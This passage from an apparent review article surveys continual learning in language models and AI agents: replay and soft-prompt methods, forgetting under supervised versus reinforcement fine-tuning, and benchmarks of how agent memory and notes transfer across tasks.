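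Unlike uniform replay, TSR has the second loss term, so these results do not isolate the effect of choosing sources. A version of TSR that replayed only the best-aligned task finished below uniform replay in three of the four settings. Replaying several tasks seems safer than relying on one imperfect prediction.

### When answer format looks like knowledge

Before training, the models scored zero on TRACE's exact-match metric, which gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format.

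Suppose a model can solve 45% of a set of science questions but scores zero because it always replies in a full sentence and the scoring program accepts only a letter. After training on unrelated multiple-choice questions, it replies with a letter and scores 45%. By Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure, this would be a jumpstart of 45 points, even though the model had learned no science.

Meng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing models after both have trained on the target task. But with only ten examples, a model may still be learning the format, and earlier training on a source with similar answers could speed this up. The gradient scores could have the same weakness. They come from starting weights that produce no correctly formatted answers, so part of each gradient probably reflects the format. Scoring the probability a model assigns to each answer option would help separate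 format from knowledge.

Format problems can look like forgetting too. DER++, one of the replay methods in the comparison, scored exactly 0% on the science questions at the end of TRACE. Random guessing among the options should get some right, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

Meng and colleagues earlier measured gains of up to 0.96 from reusing old weights, but traced about 97% of that apparent transfer to a flaw in how they evaluated merged weights.

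### Improving old tasks selectively

*Turning Back Without Forgetting*, from June 2026, tests whether training on new tasks can improve performance on old ones without replay. The language model stays frozen, and each task has its own soft prompt, a short sequence of trainable vectors placed before the input. Old prompts normally stay fixed, which prevents forgetting but also keeps later tasks from improving them. The experimenters therefore tried updating old prompts with gradients from new tasks.

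Without any constraint on these updates, accuracy fell even between related tasks. Training on Amazon reviews reduced accuracy on Yelp reviews from 60.3% to 48.2%, and training on one reading-comprehension task, MultiRC, reduced accuracy on another, BoolQ, from 83.2% to 79.2%. However, the paper's Yelp figures are inconsistent, since a later table reports that unconstrained updates from Amazon reviews raised accuracy on Yelp by 0.5 points. Both tables show a four-point loss on BoolQ.

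The proposed remedy, SABER, first selects old tasks that seem compatible with the new one. In one version, the new task's gradient must overlap with the main directions of the old task's gradients and point broadly the same way as their average. SABER then removes those main directions from the update. If the columns of $U$ span them and $g$ is the new gradient, the old prompt changes in proportion to

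$$-(I-UU^\top)g.$$

On six pairs of tasks, these restricted updates raised accuracy on the old task by an average of 2.15 points, compared with 0.7 for unconstrained updates. Updates only along the removed directions lowered it by 0.7 points. A large part of the benefit came from one pair, without which the averages are about +1.0 points for restricted updates and −0.4 for unconstrained ones.

Both parts of the remedy mattered in a sequence of 15 tasks:

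| Method | Backward transfer, T5-Large | Backward transfer, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Full SABER | +1.95 | +1.75 |
| Without task selection | −1.78 | −1.38 |
| Without restricted directions | −0.75 | −0.87 |
| Without either | −1.98 | −1.82 |

The theory behind SABER proves that small enough restricted steps will not increase the new task's loss when the model uses the old prompt, but it doesn't prove that the old task will improve, so it does not guarantee these gains. A small step at right angles to the old task's average gradient would leave that task's loss almost unchanged. Any improvement must come from directions that the stored subspace misses, or from effects too large for this approximation. The extra computation also increased training time by about 34% for T5-Large and 44% for Llama in one version of the method.

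### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

SABER restricts which weights can change, but the training signal may also affect what a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement fine-tuning rewards good answers that the model generates itself. Several studies have found that reinforcement fine-tuning preserves existing abilities better.

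Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. A teacher may always answer correctly but prefer certain wordings, such as "four" over "4". In supervised training the model learns to copy that preference, whereas reinforcement learning can reward both wordings equally.

In their model, there are two possible answers, and each has several wordings. The model chooses the wording with the highest score. If $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the average weights for the wordings of each answer, and $\beta_a$ is the difference between wording $a$'s weights and that average, the model chooses answer 1 when

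$$\langle \alpha_1-\alpha_0,x\rangle+\max_{a\in A_1}\langle\beta_a,x\rangle-\max_{a\in A_0}\langle\beta_a,x\rangle>0.$$

Here $x$ is the question, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the two sets of wordings. The first term reflects the meaning of the answer, and the other two reflect style. If the teacher strongly prefers one wording of answer 1 but has a weaker preference for answer 0, supervised training can raise the top score for answer 1 enough to change some answers on an old task.

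Liang and colleagues prove that this causes some forgetting under supervised training and none under reinforcement learning. The proof assumes that the model starts with perfect accuracy on the old task and no preference among wordings, that the new questions are not centered on zero, and that reinforcement learning uses exact average gradients. Real language models already prefer some wordings. The result shows that correct examples can cause forgetting, but not that the effect is large in practice.

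In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach showed that supervised fine-tuning with lower learning rates often learns new tasks nearly as well while forgetting much less. On a tool-use task, one setup with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 points lower than a more aggressive one but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. In another setting, supervised training matched the new-task score of a reinforcement learning method with essentially no loss of earlier abilities.

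They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model generates an answer and a copy that has seen the example solution guides its predictions. This trains on the model's own answers, as reinforcement does, but without a reward. The table gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss across nine earlier abilities, after choosing settings that balanced the two:

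| New task | Supervised | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | +34.6 / −1.4 | +37.0 / −3.2 |
| Tool use | +28.5 / −2.7 | +28.5 / −2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | +23.3 / −9.9 | +26.7 / −5.4 |

Supervised training was competitive with self-distillation on the first two tasks but clearly worse on the bar exam. Self-distillation worked well over a wider range of learning rates. When the model learned chemistry and then tool use, supervised training with a lower learning rate in the second stage retained chemistry about as well as self-distillation.

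Most of the losses occurred when the model had to write an answer, such as code or a mathematical solution. Scores on multiple-choice tests were more stable. This pattern fits the idea that fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to express an answer more than its stored knowledge, though Joshi and colleagues did not test the same knowledge in both formats.

The training signal mattered far more in a robot experiment. *Simple Recipe Works* replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the spatial suite, and success on unseen tasks fell to 1.1%, compared with 57.1% after reinforcement learning. Given the findings of Joshi and colleagues, it is worth testing whether gentler supervised training would avoid much of this loss.

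Reinforcement learning does not reliably improve untrained tasks either. In *CARE-RL* (2026), training a language model only on mathematics raised its mathematics score from 53.5 to 61.7, but its chat score fell from 37.9 to 37.0 and its instruction-following score from 28.7 to 27.6. When the model was trained on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, its instruction-following score was 38.6 after the first stage and 36.7 at the end, a loss of about a fifth of the original gain. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that when chat and mathematics were trained in sequence, reinforcement learning on the first domain could limit how much the model learned on the second.

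Reinforcement learning on later tasks can also improve performance on an earlier one. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small language model on a calendar task and then on other social tasks, including bargaining. The final model scored 0.742 on the calendar task, compared with 0.540 for a model trained only on that task. If the first model also scored about 0.540 after its calendar training, the later training added about 0.2. The paper chose the task order by measuring how each task affected the others.

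Developers already train general-purpose models on one domain after another. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started with human preferences, then moved to instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) concludes that no single order is best for every model, because interference between domains depends on the model's existing behavior and the training data. It combines domains that do not conflict into a shared reinforcement learning stage. To recover performance lost during earlier, more specialized stages, it uses a separate distillation stage in which teacher models guide the model's own answers across several domains.

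## AI agents that carry experience forward without retraining

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, executing the commands it writes and adding the results to its input. When the model's weights stay fixed, anything the agent carries from one task to the next is text or files that it can read again, such as the earlier conversation, code saved in a working directory, or notes. If an agent finds that a database stores prices in cents and this fact stays in its input, it can answer the next question about prices correctly on its first query.

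Because the model's weights are fixed, a new task can't overwrite what it learned in training. Transfer can still fail if the agent doesn't look up the right note, if it follows a note that doesn't apply, or if software drops details when it shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input limit.

The natural fresh learner to compare against is the same agent with its history and files wiped before each task. Both agents have identical weights, so any consistent difference in their scores comes from the accumulated text and files. The comparison alone doesn't show which part of that material caused the difference.

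### Six domains with hidden structure

Asawa and colleagues use this control in Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026. Each of its six domains has regularities that an agent can discover only by working in it. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 trial queries per question. Column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The score for a correct answer is the fraction of the 15 queries left unused. In another domain, the agent maps occupied radio channels over 90 scans, although transmitters can fall silent for long periods. The other four are fixing bugs in two software projects, estimating survival from studies of a fictional disease, playing poker against opponents with fixed strategies, and forecasting furniture sales.

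Asawa and colleagues report normalized gain, here the improvement over the reset agent as a share of its headroom. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 of a possible 40 points on the database questions with its history and 8.20 without it. Its normalized gain was

$$\frac{22.05-8.20}{40-8.20}=0.436,$$

or 43.6%. Averages over all six domains were lower:

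| Model | How it carried experience | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full conversation history | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model rewrites | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves relevant ones | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full conversation history | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% |
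| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model rewrites | 7.8% |

Keeping the whole conversation gave the best result, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that this beats dedicated memory systems. The comparison within each model is less one-sided, because they did not run Mem0 or ACE with Sonnet 4.6, and Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at about nine points either side for GPT-5.4 with its full history. The results do show that the memory systems did not reliably improve on the full history, and that ACE cost more than three times as much to run. Keeping everything may work less well over sequences much longer than these, which have at most 120 problems.

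The same kind of memory can help in one domain and hurt in another. With the notepad, Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain of any system on sales forecasts, where its total score rose from 4.3 to 10.1 out of 12. In poker, the notepad cut the model's winnings from about 2.6 to 1.0 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per hand.

Asawa and colleagues also separately measure the gain on the first problem after conditions change, such as the first hand against a new opponent. This is the closest their benchmark comes to a jumpstart, because the agent has had no feedback under the new conditions. GPT-5.4 showed almost no gain at these points with either its full history or ACE, so it benefited mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad did best. There are few such points, and the database domain has just one after the start, at question 21.

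At that point the experimenters have changed the database. Current electronics prices are in a new column, but the old column remains. The dates of musical instrument reviews have moved to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original date values are gone. Many old queries should therefore still run and return plausible but wrong answers. Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly stuck to early, incorrect beliefs and struggled to revise them even after being told their answers were wrong.

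Agents also made the opposite mistake. In the sales domain, one agent scored 0.945, concluded that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame, and forecast no growth for the next five years. When its score fell to 0.936, it switched to growth of about 16% a year for the same product. It gave the latest feedback more weight than several years of sales data. An agent in the medical domain had useful records from earlier studies but dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to a different study and submitted the same estimates for all of them.

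### Consecutive research projects

Experience can affect an agent's first attempt at a task very differently from its final result. Qin, Deng and colleagues measured both in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), a study of agents doing machine-learning research. For each task, an agent had 30 minutes to write code, train models and submit any number of solutions, and it then chose one as final. The agent could see its scores on development data, and the experimenters later scored every submission on hidden test data.

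The tasks came in nine series of three to five. One series had five classification tasks that shared the same 150 input features but each used a different rule for the answer. In others, agents searched for formulas, forecast electricity use or road traffic, or made predictions from tables of real data. Methods could carry over within a series, but an old solution would not solve a new task. Datasets had neutral names so that agents could not recognize well-known ones. A persistent agent resumed its previous session and kept its files, while a reset agent began each task with a new session and an empty workspace. Leaving out the first task of each series, where there is nothing to carry over, gives 32 comparisons per agent.

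The first valid solution is the nearest thing here to a jumpstart, although the agent has usually spent several minutes with the new data before submitting it. The second measure averages the best score so far over the whole 30 minutes and counts it as zero until a valid solution exists. Gains are the persistent agent's score minus the reset agent's, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Agent | Reset agent's final score | Gain in first solution | Gain in time-averaged best score | Gain in final solution |
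|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |

Four of the five agents made a better first attempt with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with a clearly better solution. The agents with the highest reset scores gained least on their first attempts, perhaps because they had less room to improve. Five agents are too few to establish this pattern, especially since they ran in three different software environments.

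A single series can dominate these averages. In the formula-search series, GPT-5.6-Sol's first solutions were 34.5 points worse with experience than without it. Excluding that series would raise its average from −1.0 to about +3.2. Sonnet 4.6's final gain comes mostly from the same series (+41.2) and one on energy forecasting (+18.5). Its average gain over the other seven is about +1.2.

The persistent agents' lead was largest early on. Averaged over the five agents, their best score so far was 24.0 points above the reset agents' after a quarter of the time, 15.7 points above at the halfway mark, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the end. The first gap is partly due to the scoring rule, which gives an agent zero until it produces a valid solution. Reset agents took between 8.5 and 18.7 minutes on average to produce one, so many still scored zero at the quarter mark of seven and a half minutes.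 The later convergence resembles how a head start in a language model's weights fades with further training, but here the reset agent catches up by running more experiments.

### Why persistent agents were ahead

Qin and colleagues removed possible causes of the lead one at a time. They compared runs after the same number of valid solutions, then measured time from each run's first valid solution, and finally also subtracted that solution's score. The figures are gains in the time-averaged score, except in the column for equal numbers of solutions, which limits both runs to the smaller count.

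| Agent | Full 30 minutes | Equal number of solutions | Clock starts at first solution | First score also subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +6.5 | +6.6 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.7 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +0.5 | −3.2 |

Nearly all of Kimi K3's lead from experience disappears when time is measured from the first solution. It produced that solution in 9.5 minutes with experience and 18.7 without, so experience mainly saved it time. Sonnet 4.6 was also faster with experience, at 7.7 minutes against 16.3, but it kept a lead of more than six points because its first solutions were better. When the first score is also subtracted, experience gives no agent an advantage. Experience gave agents an earlier or better start, but there is no sign that it made them better at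 improving a solution.

A good first solution leaves less room for improvement, so the last column does not show that experience made the agents worse at improving their solutions, either. GPT-5.4 improved by an average of only 1.1 points after its first solution with experience, compared with 5.3 without, but its first solution also scored higher with experience.

Some persistent agents found a good solution and then discarded it. GPT-5.6-Sol reused its earlier forecasting code on a related energy task and had a model with a test error of 0.545 after four and a half minutes. It then kept tuning the model to the development data and chose a final version with a test error of 1.049, twice the reset agent's 0.523. Across all tasks, though, persistent and reset agents lost similar amounts by choosing the wrong final solution, so these choices do not explain why the early lead faded.

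A correct lesson can also be applied too widely. Opus 5 once ran out of time with nothing submitted, and recorded a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes. On a later task it followed the rule, trained a model on part of the data and submitted only two solutions. The reset agent submitted eight and scored 0.998 on the task's measure, compared with 0.978 for the agent that followed the rule. Other programs were also using the same computer during this series, which may have contributed to the difference.

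Most of these comparisons use one persistent run and one reset run. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times, but only for GPT-5.6-Sol. Its gains in first and final solutions varied by at most 0.75 points, but its time-averaged gain varied by up to 7.14 points, more than the gain reported for either GPT-5.6-Sol or GPT-5.4.

The series are also short. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 worked on the same weather forecast after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first solution was 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points better, respectively, than in a fresh run. The benefit did not grow between four and six earlier tasks, but each condition was run only once, so this could be chance. The final solution was slightly worse than the fresh run's in all three cases.

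### Related and unrelated notes

A persistent session contains old code, habits of work and knowledge of the subject all at once. To isolate the knowledge, Qin and colleagues started a new session for every task in the energy series and let information pass only through written cards. After each task, the agent recorded its claims, the evidence for them, and when they might fail. Some runs received matched cards from earlier tasks in the series, some received shuffled cards from an unrelated series, and some received none. The differences between matched and shuffled cards, in points, were:

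| Agent | First solution | Time-averaged best score | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +3.9 | −27.3 | −3.2 |
| Opus 5 | +2.6 | −15.5 | +1.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −2.9 | +25.6 | −0.2 |

For three of the four agents, relevant notes improved the first solution but lowered the time-averaged score. Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse. With only four tasks per agent, such large differences may partly be noise, but relevant notes did not consistently improve final solutions.

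The shuffled cards also change how to interpret the gains over runs without cards. Matched cards raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 5.0, while shuffled cards raised them by 14.9 and 4.8. Without the shuffled condition, researchers could have credited these gains to knowledge of energy data. General advice on running experiments may have helped instead, or the runs without cards may have gone badly. In at least one task, the shuffled cards came from other forecasting problems, so they could have contained useful forecasting methods even though their subject was unrelated.

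Two forecasting tasks show how notes can help or mislead an agent. On solar power data, matched cards suggested combining a repeating pattern with a correction for what the pattern missed. The agent checked the new data, found that the old repeat length was wrong, and changed it. Its first model had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 with shuffled cards, but the final errors were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.48. On another energy task, Sonnet 4.6 received 21 cards that closely matched the data and recommended one kind of model. It had a working solution in 9.2 minutes, compared with 21.4 with shuffled cards, but it never moved beyond that kind of model and finished with a larger error (0.588 compared with 0.543).

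### From one domain to another

Notes from a different kind of task are less likely to contain usable details, but they may still contain useful ways of working. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested this in April 2026 with coding agents on six benchmarks, ranging from short programming problems to repairs in large software projects and machine-learning research. They ran an agent on every benchmark and stored what it did in four formats. When testing on one benchmark, they removed all memories from that benchmark and gave the agent the three most relevant ones from the others. The agent therefore had no stored experience of the benchmark it was facing. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved at least once in three attempts:

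| Memories from other benchmarks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Full record of commands and results | 53.4% |
| Reusable sequences of actions | 53.8% |
| Summary of what happened and why | 54.6% |
| General insight, without task details | 56.0% |

General insights improved results by 3.7 points for GPT-5-mini, 2.6 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 for Qwen3-Coder. More abstract memories transferred better. Full records lowered success on command-line tasks from 31.5% to 27.0%, whereas insights raised it to 36.0%. An agent that reads an old record may copy commands that don't work with its current files or software versions.

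Kim and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to classify why agents succeeded with insights on tasks they had failed without them. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Most came from procedures such as inspecting the code before editing it, checking the required output format, and writing a quick test. Such advice should help with almost any programming task, so a fixed list of good habits might have worked as well as transferred insights. Comparing transferred insights with such a list, or with insights chosen at random, would test whether it matters which experience the insights come from.

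The same habits sometimes caused failures. Agents that wrote their own tests could treat a solution as correct when it passed those tests but missed part of the specification. Another agent applied a file-writing routine from R to a C++ program. Kim and colleagues tried having a model select or rewrite the memories for each task, but on three benchmarks both methods did worse than retrieving the most similar memories.

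These experiments show how memories from other domains affect an agent with no experience of the new one, but not whether those memories still help once the agent starts collecting experience there. In October 2026, *Use and Disuse* by Zeng, Liu and colleagues measured the two effects separately. The agents did household tasks in a simulated home, then simulated science experiments. With frozen memory, every science task started from the same household memories, and nothing carried over between science tasks. With growing memory, the agents also accumulated experience from the science tasks, and control runs of the same sequence began with an empty memory. All the systems used the same language model, which made 48.8% progress on the science tasks without any memory.

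| Memory system | Frozen household memory | Growing memory, starting empty | Growing memory, starting with household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocam | 78.9% | 55.9% | 75.1% |
| ACE | 62.7% | 52.5% | 66.5% |
| HiAgent | 42.7% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Letta | 40.8% | 59.3% | 54.5% |
| A-Mem | 42.1% | 73.9% | 65.9% |
| ReasoningBank | 53.3% | 48.6% | 37.4% |
| mem0 | 51.7% | 50.7% | 22.6% |

Household experience helped mem0 slightly when its memory was frozen, but reduced its score by 28.1 points when the memory could grow. ReasoningBank likewise started better but did worse over the sequence. A-Mem learned the science tasks very well from an empty memory, and household memories only hurt its performance. Testing with frozen memory alone would not have shown the harm to mem0 and ReasoningBank.

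Hippocam, developed by Zeng and colleagues, had the largest gains. It keeps the original records, condenses older ones into increasingly general summaries, and lets the agent go back to the details when needed. The other systems ranked very differently in Continual Learning Bench, where ACE gained much less than Mem0. How much a memory system helps seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the model using it.

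In the second pair of domains, agents first answered questions that combine several facts, then checked whether claims were true on the FEVER benchmark. With frozen memory, the systems scored between 55.8% and 61.8%, close to the 59.3% without memory. With growing memory, starting with the question-answering experience raised Hippocam's score by 6.0 points, from 53.9% to 59.9%, but this was only about the level of an agent with no memory. A positive transfer score can therefore come from recovering a loss that the memory system itself caused. Letta scored 69.8% when it started with an empty memory and 9.9 points lower when it started with earlier experience.

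Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results on FEVER in *LifeMem* by giving agents a memory of recorded attempts from ten environments, one of which used the same Wikipedia search tool. Without any FEVER examples, accuracy rose from 40% to 49% with GPT-4o-mini and from 39% to 46% with DeepSeek V3.2. They also report six-point gains on airline customer service tasks, which they describe as unseen. However, their list of training data includes airline tasks from the same benchmark, so that result is weaker evidence of transfer to a new environment.

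### Later experience and older tasks

Adding memories can change how an agent performs on old tasks, because a search may now return different memories or the system may have rewritten or merged the old ones. Qiu and colleagues designed LifeMem to limit both kinds of interference. It groups recorded attempts by the sequence of steps they follow and extracts a general skill from each group. For a new task, it retrieves similar attempts from the same environment, along with their groups' skills.

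After each environment, they tested the agent on it, and they tested it again after all ten. Their backward transfer score is the average relative change between the two tests, in percent:

| Memory system | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeMem | +5.7 | +3.1 | +6.7 |
| ExpeL | +3.1 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Synapse | −7.0 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| AutoSkill | −8.5 | −9.1 | −6.2 |

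LifeMem was the only system whose average was positive with all three models, though it had small losses on household and science tasks and on tool use with DeepSeek V3.2. AutoSkill, which extracts skills without first grouping the attempts, lost 29% on household and science tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Like other ratios, these relative changes give extra weight to environments where the agent was weak.

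LifeMem's performance depended on the order of its experience, even though it kept the recorded attempts. With GPT-4o-mini, its average score was 44.1 when similar environments came one after another and 39.6 when attempts arrived in random order. Holding back the randomly ordered attempts and adding them five at a time raised the latter score to 41.6. Order probably matters because LifeMem assigns each attempt to a group as it arrives, so early attempts shape the groups that later ones join.

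Improvements on old tasks may also be short-lived. In *Is One Score Enough?* (May 2026), Dong, Wang and colleagues had agents answer a stream of questions and update their memory after each one, then retested old questions after various numbers of further updates. With Qwen3-8B, backward transfer was often positive after a few updates but usually shrank or fluctuated over longer stretches, while the drop from each question's best earlier result generally grew. One simple method, which shows the model only its most recent experiences, could fall below its original accuracy once an old question was no longer among them.

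Many systems barely improved when they retried a question right after storing it with the feedback on their answer. The gain was often less than five percentage points and sometimes negative. Much of the information never became usable, which limits how much of the later decline forgetting can explain.

Dong and colleagues also tested the memories on questions outside the stream. On a benchmark of programming-interface questions, G-Memory raised accuracy within the stream from 64.5% to 80.8%. On held-out questions of the same kind, accuracy was 67.5% with G-Memory and 67.8% without memory. On household tasks, every memory system tested on held-out tasks scored below the 75.0% that the model reached without memory, although most had improved the model's results within the stream. These held-out scores move in steps of about four points, so there were probably only a couple of dozen tasks.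 Still, the results suggest that a rising score within a stream should not be treated as evidence of transfer to new tasks.

In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) chose the intervening tasks for their effect on a particular old task, which none of the studies above did. They first estimated which tasks help or harm each other by putting one task into a model's prompt as an example and checking whether the model's score on another rose or fell. An agent then attempted a probe task, practiced on five helpful tasks, and attempted the probe again. After that it worked through 100 more tasks, 70% of which were either helpful or harmful to the probe according to the estimates. It repeated the probe at intervals but stored nothing from it, so any change had to come from the other tasks.

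Yang and colleagues report gains and losses relative to the second probe separately, and subtracting the losses from the gains gives the net change. On programming tasks, the retrieval system HippoRAG-v2 gained about 5 points when most of the later tasks were helpful and lost about 10 when most were harmful. Even with mostly helpful tasks, six of the eight systems had a net loss, one of them negligible. Most of the eight still did better than on their first attempt, before they had any experience.

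Results were worse on tasks that required several rounds of tool use. On these tasks, five of the eight systems averaged below their first attempt, even when most of the experience should have helped. One possible reason is that the estimates of what would help came from showing a model a single example, whereas an agent has to find the useful experience among dozens of stored tasks.
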